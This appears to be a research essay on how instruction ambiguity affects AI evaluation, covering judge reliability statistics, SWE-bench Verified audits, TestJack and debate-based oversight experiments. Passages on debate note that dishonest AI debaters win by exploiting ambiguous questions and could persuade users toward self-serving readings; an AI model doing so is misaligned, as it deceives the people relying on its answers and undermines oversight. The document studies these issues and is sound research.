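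Pooling scores from different judges can make randomness look larger than it is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models scored the same answers 50 times each. Their reliability coefficients imply that random error made up 42% of the variance for one model and 23% for the other. But the paper's pooled figure for random noise is 44.7%, higher than either. The pooled figure probably includes stable differences between the judges, such as one being stricter, which would be separated in a crossed analysis.

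A small pilot can show where the variation in scores comes from before the full study. In an example from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three models judged the safety of 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the judges' disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Messing suggests recalibrating or removing a judge whose average is far from the others', and reviewing the particular responses on which judges disagree.

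Repeat error contributed less than 0.5% in that example, but only because it averaged out over so many verdicts. It was a large part of the variance in single verdicts. An ambiguity study can't ignore repeat error, because it has to measure disagreement on each task separately, from far fewer verdicts.

### When an evaluator could defend either verdict

Evaluators sometimes notice two readings of a task and think either verdict would be reasonable. If the form only allows "pass" or "fail", they have to pick one, and the researcher never learns that they also found the other reasonable.

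In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one verdict seems right. It can arise because context is missing or because a term in the criteria, such as "toxic", is vague. Their alternative to a forced choice is a "response set", in which evaluators mark every verdict they consider reasonable. They prove that forced choices cannot reveal how common each response set is unless evaluators have instructions for choosing between verdicts that seem equally right. One way to provide this is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option.

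In all four cases in the table, evaluators who must choose one verdict pass an output half the time. Two response sets conflict if they have no verdict in common.

| What evaluators think | Two evaluators' forced verdicts differ | One evaluator's repeated verdicts differ | Two evaluators' response sets conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half accept only "pass", half accept only "fail" | 50% | 0% | 50% |
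| All accept both and pick one at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| All accept both, but half always pass when unsure and half always fail | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All mark a single verdict at random without reading | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Forced verdicts collected only once can't distinguish any of these cases. Repeating the verdicts separates the first case from the last, but it makes thoughtful evaluators who accept both verdicts look careless (the second case) or as though they have different readings (the third). A study that collects both repeated verdicts and response sets can separate all four.

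Guerdan and colleagues tested nine language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. A model chosen for its agreement with people's forced choices could perform up to 31% worse than the one they chose with their own method. For toxicity, ranking the models by this agreement put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second from last, but Mistral Small was the best at deciding which texts to filter.

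These results depend on an assumption about people, because Guerdan and colleagues collected response sets from the models but only forced choices from people. They simulated the human response sets by varying how often someone who had given a negative verdict would also have accepted a positive one. When three models rated the fluency of summaries, estimates of this rate ranged from 10% to 53%. The 31% is therefore what can happen if people and models resolve their doubts differently, and nobody yet knows how often that happens.

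Response sets take more effort to fill in, but in these experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items worked almost as well as complete response sets. An ambiguity study could likewise collect both kinds for a random subset of its outputs.

### What a graded response model adds

If evaluators score outputs from 1 to 5, some of their disagreement will come from using the scale differently. A graded response model estimates this. It gives each output a quality $\theta_o$, and each evaluator a sensitivity to quality $a_e$ and a threshold $b_{ek}$ for every score $k$. The chance that the evaluator gives a score of at least $k$ is

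$$P(Y_{eo} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a_e(\theta_o - b_{ek}))}$$

Suppose an output has a quality of 1 and two evaluators each have a sensitivity of 2. The lenient one has a threshold of 0.5 for a score of 4, so she gives the output at least a 4 with a probability of 73%. The strict one has a threshold of 1.5, so his probability is 27%. They will often disagree, but they would rank outputs in the same order, so their disagreement is not evidence about the instruction. A third evaluator with a threshold of 0.5 but a sensitivity of only 0.2 barely responds to quality. He gives at least a 4 to this output 52% of the time and to a poor one (with a quality of −1) 43% of the time.

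The model assumes that each output has a single quality, but this fails when people read the task differently. A summary of the meeting can be excellent on one reading and useless on the other. An evaluator who often has the less popular reading will look insensitive, like the third evaluator above. So the researcher should fit the model and then check whether the disagreement it can't explain is larger on tasks with high ambiguity scores.

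*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to language models used as judges, treating slightly reworded versions of the same prompt as different evaluators. One result is useful for choosing the form's rating scale. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue was, the estimated share of variance that reflected quality rather than measurement error was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. Seven points brought no consistent improvement.

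Evaluators could also compare two outputs instead of scoring each one. In Anand's experiments, judges agreed much more closely about which systems were better when they made comparisons, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its output appeared first. The extra agreement could be a disadvantage in an ambiguity study, because two people who disagree about which document to summarise may still agree on which of two meeting summaries is better written.

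### How noise weakens the correlation

Random error in the ambiguity score and in the measure of disagreement both push their correlation towards zero. If reliability is the share of a measure's variance that isn't random error,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of score} \times \text{reliability of outcome}}$$

If the true correlation between the score and the outcome is 0.6, and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, the researcher should expect to observe a correlation of about $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.33$. Detecting that correlation with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 70 tasks.

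A reliability of 0.5 is realistic. The SWE-bench raters had an alpha of 0.24. If we treat that as the reliability of one rater, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of $0.24k / (1 + 0.24(k-1))$, which is 0.49 for three raters. Adding raters reduces the number of tasks the study needs:

| Raters per task | Reliability of the average rating | Expected correlation | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
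| 1 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 150 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 73 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 54 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 46 |

Reading an instruction takes much less time than judging several outputs, so going from three raters to six is probably good value.

With seventy tasks, we can show that the correlation isn't zero, but we can't measure it well. If the observed correlation is 0.33, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.52. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6}$ to remove the effect of noise gives a range of 0.19 to 0.96 for the true correlation, even if we know both reliabilities exactly. With 300 tasks, the range would be 0.41 to 0.78.

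The corrected correlation applies to a perfectly reliable score, which nobody has. Someone deciding whether to use the existing score should correct only for noise in the outcome, which gives $0.33 / \sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.43$.

The true correlation could also be well below 0.6. In the HealthBench study, missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 but explained only about 3% of the variance. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.17, which would take about 260 tasks to detect. Averaging over several outputs and evaluators should make the correlation for whole tasks somewhat higher. Uncertainty in the medicine made no difference, with an odds ratio of 1.01, which is some reason to ask raters about the instruction rather than about how contested the subject is.

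Dropping ambiguous tasks beforehand weakens the correlation further, because it leaves less variation in the score. If $u$ is the standard deviation of the scores that remain divided by the original standard deviation, the correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

If the scores follow a bell curve and the researcher drops the more ambiguous half, $u$ is about 0.60 and a correlation of 0.33 falls to 0.21. The study would then need about 185 of the remaining tasks instead of 70. The formula assumes that disagreement rises steadily with the score. If it rises only among the most ambiguous tasks, dropping them could eliminate the correlation.

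### Controlling for difficulty, length and domain

To test whether the score adds anything to simpler predictors, the researcher can fit a regression to the tasks:

$$D_t = b_0 + b_1 A_t + b_2 H_t + b_3 \log L_t + g_{d(t)} + \varepsilon_t$$

$D_t$ is disagreement on task $t$ after subtracting repeat error, $A_t$ is the ambiguity score, $H_t$ is difficulty, $L_t$ is instruction length, and $g_{d(t)}$ is a separate constant for each domain, such as coding or health. The coefficient $b_1$ estimates how much disagreement rises with each point of ambiguity among tasks of the same difficulty, length and domain. The researcher should also check whether including $A_t$ improves predictions for the tasks set aside at the start, since adding a variable always improves the fit to the original data at least slightly.

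Difficulty should come from people who estimate it before any model attempts the task, because ambiguity can itself raise the models' failure rate.

Controlling for a sensible measure of difficulty won't remove all of difficulty's influence. Suppose disagreement depends only on difficulty, with a correlation of 0.6, and ambiguity has a correlation of 0.5 with difficulty. If the measure of difficulty has a reliability of 0.6, the regression will still give ambiguity a standardised coefficient of 0.14. A larger study would make this false effect more statistically significant.

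### Clarifying half the tasks at random

An experiment avoids that problem. Someone who doesn't know the scores writes a clarified version of every instruction. The researcher then randomly chooses half of the tasks at each ambiguity level to appear in clarified form, and new evaluators judge the same outputs as before. If the score measures ambiguity, clarification should reduce disagreement most where the score was high. Earlier experiments found that clarification can reduce disagreement, but they mostly clarified items already known to be ambiguous, so they couldn't test this prediction.

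In regression form, with $C_t$ equal to 1 for clarified tasks and 0 for the rest,

$$D_t = b_0 + b_1 A_t + b_2 C_t + b_3 (A_t \times C_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

and the prediction is that $b_3$ is negative. But a negative $b_3$ isn't quite enough. In this made-up example, raw disagreement falls further on high-scoring tasks in two of the three cases:

| What clarification does | Low-scoring tasks, before and after | High-scoring tasks, before and after |
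|---|---|---|
| Removes ambiguity | 20%, 18% | 40%, 22% |
| Only makes evaluators more careful | 20%, 15% | 40%, 30% |
| Nothing | 20%, 20% | 40%, 40% |

In the second case, disagreement falls by a quarter in both groups. The fall is larger in percentage points on high-scoring tasks only because those tasks started with more disagreement. The researcher should therefore compare proportional reductions too, and give some of the unclarified tasks extra text of similar length that doesn't clarify the task, such as a reminder to read the instruction closely.

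The experiment needs more tasks than the correlation does. If the extra reduction on high-scoring tasks is as large as the original gap between high- and low-scoring ones, detecting it takes roughly 280 tasks instead of 70. Giving both versions of every task to separate groups of evaluators would reduce that number, because the two versions of each task could be compared directly.

Clarifying a task can also produce agreement on something nobody wanted. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell how researchers wrote rules for classifying television violence that were so strict that their coders agreed closely. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The person who set the task should therefore approve each clarified version before the experiment begins.

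### Results that would count against the score

The analysis plan should say in advance what would count as failure, as Rhodes did for his test of fuller instructions. These results would be bad for the score:

- On the tasks set aside for the final test, the confidence interval excludes any correlation large enough to be useful.
- The score predicts evaluators' disagreement with themselves as well as it predicts their disagreement with each other. It would then probably be measuring how tiring or difficult the outputs are to judge.
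- The score predicts disagreement between forced verdicts but not conflicts between response sets.
- Clarification reduces disagreement by the same proportion at every score, or works no better than the extra text that settles nothing.
- Evaluators disagree on high-scoring tasks, but their written descriptions of what the task required are the same.
- The score predicts disagreement only until the regression includes length and difficulty.

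A prediction can fail even when the score is good. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for a failure: the test doesn't measure the property, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of it. If high-scoring tasks don't produce more varied outputs, for example, the theory may be wrong, because a model with a strong default reading will use it every time. If evaluators also agree on high-scoring tasks, the researcher should check how they described each task. If the descriptions differ, the instruction was ambiguous but the outputs happened to satisfy everyone, and a new set of outputs might give a different result.

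## What happened when tasks rated ambiguous were removed?

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, the 500 coding tasks that OpenAI kept after screening 1,699. Developers rated each issue's clarity from 0 to 3 and, on a similar scale, whether the task's hidden tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three raters gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or reported another major problem.

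| Result of the screening | Share of 1,699 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear issue | 38.3% | 651 |
| Tests that might reject valid solutions | 61.1% | 1,038 |
| Removed for any reason | 68.3% | 1,160 |
| Passed | 31.7% | 539 |

Few tasks were removed only because their issues were unclear. The ratings of the tests were enough to remove 61.1% of tasks, so unclear issues alone can account for at most another 7.2%, or about 120 tasks. At least four in five of the tasks with unclear issues also had tests that a rater considered unfair. This overlap isn't surprising, because the tests come from one particular fix and will probably reject some of the others if an issue allows several.

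OpenAI reduced the set from 539 tasks to 500 by keeping as many as possible of those that raters thought would take over an hour and drawing the rest at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 are that long. About 377 of the original 1,699 were, so roughly 12% of the long tasks passed the screening, compared with 37% of the shorter ones. Removing flagged tasks from a collection of open-ended work may likewise remove most of the long ones.

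GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The loss of long tasks explains only a little of this. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the long tasks in the original set, it would have solved $16/0.778 = 20.6\%$ of the short ones, and a set in which 91% of the tasks were short would have raised its score only to 18.7%. OpenAI also found that scores rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty.

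The two scores also suggest that some of the removed tasks were solvable. If GPT-4o had solved none of them, its original score would have been about $0.317 \times 33.2 = 10.5\%$. To reach 16%, it must have solved around 8% of them. OpenAI accepts that the filter was probably too strict.

The higher score is weak evidence about ambiguity ratings, because OpenAI removed tasks with unclear issues and tasks with unfair tests at the same time. A fairer comparison would be between tasks whose only problem was an unclear issue, of which there were at most about 120, and tasks that passed on both scales.

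### What the ratings missed

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the tasks that were kept. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It ran its model o3 on every task 64 times and selected the 138 tasks (27.6%) that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they reported.

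At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or 82, had a serious flaw:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%, 49 tasks)** enforce one way of writing the solution. In a task from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A correct solution that uses any other name fails.
- **Wide tests (18.8%, 26 tasks)** check for behaviour that the issue never requests. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
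- **Other flaws (5.1%, 7 tasks)** did not fit either group.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Suppose 80 of 500 tasks (16%) are unfair because nobody can pass their tests without inside knowledge, and a model solves 85% of the other 420. It will fail the 80 unfair tasks and 63 fair ones, so 56% of its failures will be on unfair tasks. A better model that solves 95% of the fair tasks will fail only 21 of them, which raises the unfair share of failures to 79% even though the benchmark is the same.

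The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI about its own runs of the benchmark, mentions an earlier estimate of 5–10% and is now labeled "Flawed".

All three raters had passed all 82 tasks on both ratings, so removing every task that even one rater flagged still left many problems. The original raters were not necessarily experts in the software. There were twice as many auditors, and they were looking at tasks that a strong model kept failing, which makes unstated requirements easier to find.

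Some models pass unfair tests because they have seen the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Memorised answers would make any rating of ambiguity or fairness look worse at predicting failure than it is.

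### Clear instructions and an unstated standard

The SymPy issue clearly describes which root the function misses and gives an example. A rater who saw only the issue could fairly give it a 0, the clearest rating, but a developer who fixed exactly what it describes would still fail.

The same thing can happen when people do the grading. "Summarise this morning's meeting in half a page for the five project members" is a clear request. But if the evaluators' checklist requires a summary to include next quarter's budget, a good summary without the budget will fail. Scoring only the request's clarity would not reveal this problem. A rater has to read the request and the checklist together and ask whether all reasonable responses would pass.

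This kind of flaw may not make evaluators disagree, because everyone who applies the checklist will fail the summary, but it makes their shared verdict wrong. Without a checklist, each evaluator has to decide what a good summary contains, and they disagree again.

This could be called a fault in the instructions or in the grading, and the choice is partly a matter of taste. OpenAI renamed "wide tests" as "underspecified prompts" in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Both terms describe the same mismatch, and either adding the missing requirement to the issue or removing it from the tests could fix it.

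Aggarwal and Hu found 112 tasks in OpenAI's original ratings where all three raters had called the issue clear but also said that the tests might reject valid solutions. A filter based only on clarity would have kept all 112.

### Later audits

Aggarwal and Hu flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro only when both of their judging models predicted that a task's tests would reject some reasonable solution. OpenAI's later audit, published in July 2026, also covered SWE-Bench Pro. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepSWE, whose creators wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and reviewed them.

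| Audit | Tasks covered | Share with a problem | Did it use model attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | At least 59.4% | Yes, to choose the tasks |
| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 23% | No |
| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 35% | No |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 27.4% (automated pipeline), 34.1% (engineers) | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues, DeepSWE | 113 | 25.7% | Yes |

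The percentages measure different things. OpenAI's figures for SWE-Bench Pro, for example, include tests too weak to catch incomplete work, a flaw that has little to do with ambiguity. The figures could also be too low, because the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after this audit.

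Of these audits, only Aggarwal and Hu's scored tasks without relying on anyone's attempts at them, and its scores were strongly related to success. The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. The flagged tasks make up less than a quarter of the benchmark but account for nearly two thirds of these submissions' failures. At every level of difficulty, the gap in solve rates between flagged and unflagged tasks was more than 50 percentage points.

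A small part of that relationship may come from how the prompt was developed. Aggarwal and Hu developed it partly on tasks known to be fine, and one condition for "fine" was that at least 90% of the top submissions had solved the task. The two judging models may also have seen discussions of the benchmark's flaws during training. On tasks not used to develop the prompt, the models flagged 89% of those that human auditors had called unfair and 4% of those known to be fine, but these were all fairly clear cases.

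Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed the tests. A language model loosened the tests for the flagged tasks so that they no longer enforced unstated details. Aggarwal and Hu then regraded 2,186 attempts that had failed only the tests written for the fix, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more work through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed attempts then passed. When the model was allowed to leave tests unchanged, it changed none of the unflagged ones, and 49% of failed attempts on flagged tasks passed.

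An attempt can pass a looser test and still be wrong. One loosened pylint test accepts any absolute path that contains the word "pylint", including wrong ones. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the results partly reflect that model's opinion. Still, the difference between the two groups would be hard to explain if the flags were meaningless.

A rough guess from these results is that about 100 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 20% of the benchmark, are flawed. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of top submissions solved. If the same share of the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit are flawed, that adds about 18 to reach the total of 100.

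### Ambiguity that no test checks

Yao and colleagues found a different kind of ambiguity. Their tool, TestJack, writes new tests for requirements that a benchmark's own tests leave unchecked, and keeps the tests that the reference solution passes. It classes a requirement as ambiguous if the instructions never state it and most models usually miss it even when their work passes the official tests. A task with at least one ambiguous requirement counts as "underspecified", and 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks did.

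One of these tasks asks for a flag that shows whether a scrolling log is "following" its newest entries. The flag could mean that the view is at the end of the log, or that it is at the end and automatic scrolling is also on. The reference solution uses the second meaning, but all 30 attempts that Yao and colleagues examined used the first. In another task, a monitoring program counts successful checks after a failure. The reference solution resets the counter before it reports a recovery, so it reports 0, while all seven attempts reported 2.

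The models' outputs did not vary on the disputed point in either task, so repeated runs would not have revealed the ambiguity. The ambiguity also did not lower the benchmark scores, because the official tests never check the cases where the two readings differ. Someone reviewing the code closely might well object to it.

TestJack's rule depends on what models did, so it isn't an ambiguity score made before any output exists. It can also misclassify a clear requirement as ambiguous. Yao and colleagues point out that a model may infer an unstated requirement but not implement it, because untested behaviour earns no credit.

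Adding more tests can make this sort of ambiguity harmful. A cheaper version of TestJack applies each new test to every attempt at the task. On DeepSWE, it rejected 1,822 attempts that had passed the official tests, but a separate audit of each attempt rejected only about half of those. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified instructions. The new tests required the interpretation used in the reference solution, so attempts that followed another sensible interpretation failed.

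### A smaller exclusion in mobile apps

*MobileDev-Bench* (Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) applied OpenAI's procedure to coding tasks from mobile apps. Two people rated each of 541 tasks and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Clarity rating | Tasks | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, well specified | 309 | 57.1% | Kept if the tests were acceptable |
| 1, some blanks but a clear interpretation | 148 | 27.4% | Kept if the tests were acceptable |
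| 2, vague | 47 | 8.7% | Removed |
| 3, not enough information | 37 | 6.8% | Removed |

They rated 15.5% of issues unclear, far below the 38.3% in OpenAI's data. These tasks may be better written, but the method of combining ratings could explain most of the difference. By the earlier estimate, only 12–14% of the issues in OpenAI's data would count as unclear if a majority of raters had to agree.

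As in SWE-bench, many of the unclear tasks also had unacceptable tests. Fakorede and colleagues report 99 tasks with unacceptable tests, 55 of which were also unclear. Adding the unclear tasks with acceptable tests should give 128 removals, but they report 134 and a final set of 407, leaving six removals unexplained. Either way, at most about 35 tasks were removed solely because they were rated unclear.

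The four models they tested solved no more than 6% of the remaining tasks. The fixes change an average of 12.9 files, which probably explains much of the difficulty, but some of it could come from the tests. In 85.5% of the tasks, at least one test could not run until the official fix was in place. Fakorede and colleagues explain that this happens when a test refers to types or methods that only the fix introduces. If the issue doesn't name them, a model that chooses different names would fail, as in the pylint example. The raters were supposed to remove tasks with unreasonable tests, but they may have missed some, as the raters of SWE-bench Verified did.

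### Questions left out of debate experiments

Oversight researchers have also removed ambiguous tasks, usually to make sure each task has a correct answer to measure people against. Two of the main debate experiments took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test in which each question has four possible answers and concerns a text of several thousand words.

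Three to five people read each text without a time limit, answered the questions, and then said whether each question was "answerable and unambiguous". They could object that several answers were equally correct or that the question was unclear. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority agreed on the answer and a majority called it unambiguous. This left 6,737 of 7,620 questions, or 88.4%.

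These ratings avoid part of the problem with SWE-bench because the raters saw the possible answers, which are close to a grading standard, along with the question. But the payment scheme may have hidden some ambiguity. After the first round, raters earned a bonus for a question only if both their answer and their ambiguity rating matched the majority. Most questions were unambiguous, so a rater with a slight doubt could expect to earn more by not reporting it.

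*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used only hard questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. After each debate, the debaters said whether they thought the official answer was correct. They called it totally ambiguous or arguable 10% of the time and leaned towards calling it wrong another 3%.

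By contrast, a new group of readers had called 98.5% of a sample of Pang and colleagues' questions unambiguous. The debaters' questions were harder, and people who have spent an hour looking for evidence on both sides may notice a second reading that an ordinary reader misses. Some debaters may also have convinced themselves of the answer they had to defend.

An ambiguous question could also pass the filter fairly easily by luck. About 59% of the questions had only three untimed readers. If 80% of careful readers would choose the official answer, there is a 51% chance that three readers will all choose it. With five readers, the chance falls to 33%.

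*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter filter, keeping only questions that every untimed reader answered with the official answer and rated unambiguous. Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Study | Debaters and advisers | Judges | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
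|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 54% | 76% |

The filters were reasonable for these experiments, which tested whether debate helps a judge find an answer that the debaters know. But the advantage of 10 to 22 points applies to questions on which careful readers agree. The filters left so little variation in ambiguity that neither study could have shown whether debate helps less on ambiguous questions.

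Debate may do worse on ordinary questions than on filtered ones. In the TruthfulQA debates described earlier, dishonest debaters sometimes won by exploiting an ambiguous question, and the filters remove most chances to do that. But a dishonest consultant could do the same with no opponent to object, so debate's advantage over consultancy could shrink or grow.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* discusses another limit. Everyone in the experiment knew that the correct answer was the one the question writer had marked, so when a question was arguable, they could try to work out what the writer meant. A person who asks an AI system a question has no answer key. The right reading depends on why they are asking, which the debaters would need to know or ask about. A debater could also persuade the person to accept a reading that suits the debater's answer.

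Pang and colleagues' questions could still support a direct test. For some of them, most but not all readers called the question unambiguous. Both debate studies either passed over these questions or had no reason to single them out. Researchers could run debates on them and on questions of similar difficulty where readers were unanimous, using ambiguity ratings made years before any of the debates.

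## Should ambiguous tasks be stratified, clarified or excluded?

The answer depends on what the researcher wants to know. Tasks that have a right verdict make sense for testing whether an assistant can help non-experts reach it at all. If the researcher wants to know how much the assistant will help an office check its ordinary work, the tasks should be about as ambiguous as that work. There are five main options, and a study can combine them.

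| Option | Research question it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every task and report results by ambiguity level | How well does assistance work across the tasks people really set? | Enough tasks at every level |
| Assign more evaluators to high-score tasks | How do people split over an ambiguous task? | Evaluators' time |
| Clarify the instructions | Can people judge the work once they know what the requester wanted? | Someone has to choose a reading |
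| Accept several correct verdicts | Do evaluators avoid verdicts that nobody could defend? | More complicated ratings, and some tasks that nobody can get wrong |
| Exclude high-score tasks | Does the method work when there is a settled answer? | No result for ambiguous tasks |

Keeping every task is usually the best default, because a researcher can drop tasks from the analysis later but can't recover verdicts that nobody collected. An average score can also hide poor performance on disputed items. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of software that detects offensive language, one classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.86 on the texts that annotators agreed about most and 0.57 on those they agreed about least. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the "correct" label for a disputed text is doubtful. But a test without disputed texts would have made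 the classifier look better than it was.

Adding six evaluators for 20 tasks with four outputs each would take another 40 hours at five minutes a verdict. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) suggests that researchers may need more evaluators than they expect. On one measure, the best number of raters per item in a safety dataset rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis allowed for each rater's habits across items. Researchers would also need to weight the verdicts, because if 20 ambiguous tasks get 12 verdicts each and 80 clear ones get six, the ambiguous tasks supply a third of the verdicts but are only a fifth of the tasks.

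More evaluators can cancel out mistakes, but they can't settle which reading of a task is right. When Khan and colleagues pooled several judges' votes on each debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Those questions had settled answers, whereas if people are evenly divided between two readings, a majority vote picks one more or less by chance.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement of this kind. Three psychiatrists used eight scales to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. One scale covered how well a reply made its limits clear. On this scale, one psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 out of 5, and another gave 163 of those same replies a 2. The stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the other was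 satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Hiring more psychiatrists would show how common each view is. A clearer scoring guide could produce agreement, but only by choosing one of the two standards.

Clarifying the instructions can change a study's conclusions as well as its agreement rates. In Malaviya and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash, model evaluators preferred Gemini by 53% to 39% when neither they nor the two models had any context about the user. When the evaluators and both models had that context, the evaluators preferred GPT-4o by 68% to 32%. Human evaluators also switched, from preferring Gemini by 49% to 40% to preferring GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. But when only the evaluators had the context, the human evaluators still preferred Gemini by 51% to 41%, so most of their switch probably came from changes in the responses.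 A study that clarifies tasks before the models attempt them therefore partly tests how well the models use the clarification.

The clarification may also be wrong. Malaviya and colleagues had models write follow-up questions and sets of possible answers. Human reviewers considered about 76% of the questions important and about 75% of the answer sets complete. If there is a requester, asking them is better.

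Accepting several verdicts avoids choosing a reading, but it requires a rule for which verdicts to accept. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use a threshold $\tau$ in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of their paper on response sets. For example, "pass" could count as acceptable if at least 30% of raters consider it reasonable. They regard the choice of threshold as a policy decision. If both "pass" and "fail" meet the threshold, either verdict counts as correct, so the sandwiching gain on that task is zero however good the assistant is.

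*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) suggests collecting extra labels for low-agreement items and testing how well models predict the spread of human answers. Evaluators in an oversight study could similarly predict what percentage of their colleagues would pass an email. A prediction of 70% can be right or wrong even if the email has no single correct verdict.

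### One study with 100 tasks

The following made-up study measures the gain from sandwiching at three levels of ambiguity. The last column describes a company whose work is more ambiguous than the study's tasks.

| Ambiguity level | Tasks in the study | Sandwiching gain | Share of the company's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 20 points | 20% |
| Medium | 30 | 12 points | 30% |
| High | 20 | 2 points | 50% |

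The overall gain is the average over all 100 tasks:

$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 2 = 14 \text{ points}$$

Excluding the high level leaves 80 tasks:

$$\frac{50 \times 20 + 30 \times 12}{80} = 17 \text{ points}$$

Weighting the three gains by the company's workload gives

$$0.2 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 2 = 8.6 \text{ points}$$

The assistant is the same in all three calculations. If the study had excluded the high level and reported only the 17 points, the company could have expected about twice the benefit it would get. It also couldn't have corrected the figure, because it would have had no data on half of its work.

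Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% confidence interval for the overall gain is about 14 ± 6 points. For the company's workload it is 8.6 ± 7.5, which is wider because half of that estimate depends on 20 tasks. This is another reason to include extra high-score tasks from the start. Reweighting also assumes that the study's tasks are similar to the company's tasks with the same score, which is doubtful if one set is coding tasks and the other is medical advice.

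### Excluding before and after the verdicts

Excluding outputs on which evaluators disagreed is riskier than using a pre-output ambiguity score. Disagreement is one of the study's outcomes, and it partly reflects evaluators' mistakes.

In a hypothetical study where every task is perfectly clear, evaluators make pass-or-fail judgments, and each is right 70% of the time without help and 80% with help. Three evaluators judge each output independently, and the researcher keeps only unanimous verdicts. Without help, all three are right $0.7^3 = 34.3\%$ of the time and all wrong $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of the time, so $34.3/37.0 = 92.7\%$ of the kept verdicts are correct. With help, $51.2/52.0 = 98.5\%$ are correct.

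| Outputs in the analysis | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Only those with unanimous verdicts | 92.7% | 98.5% | 5.8 points |
| Those kept by a pre-output score that is pure noise | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

The disagreement filter makes evaluators look far more accurate than they are and cuts the gain almost in half, even though there was no ambiguity to remove. It also keeps 52% of the assisted outputs but only 37% of the unassisted ones, so the two groups may no longer be comparable. If the researcher fixes the cut-off in advance, a worthless pre-output score wastes data but doesn't bias the result, because the score can't depend on mistakes made later.

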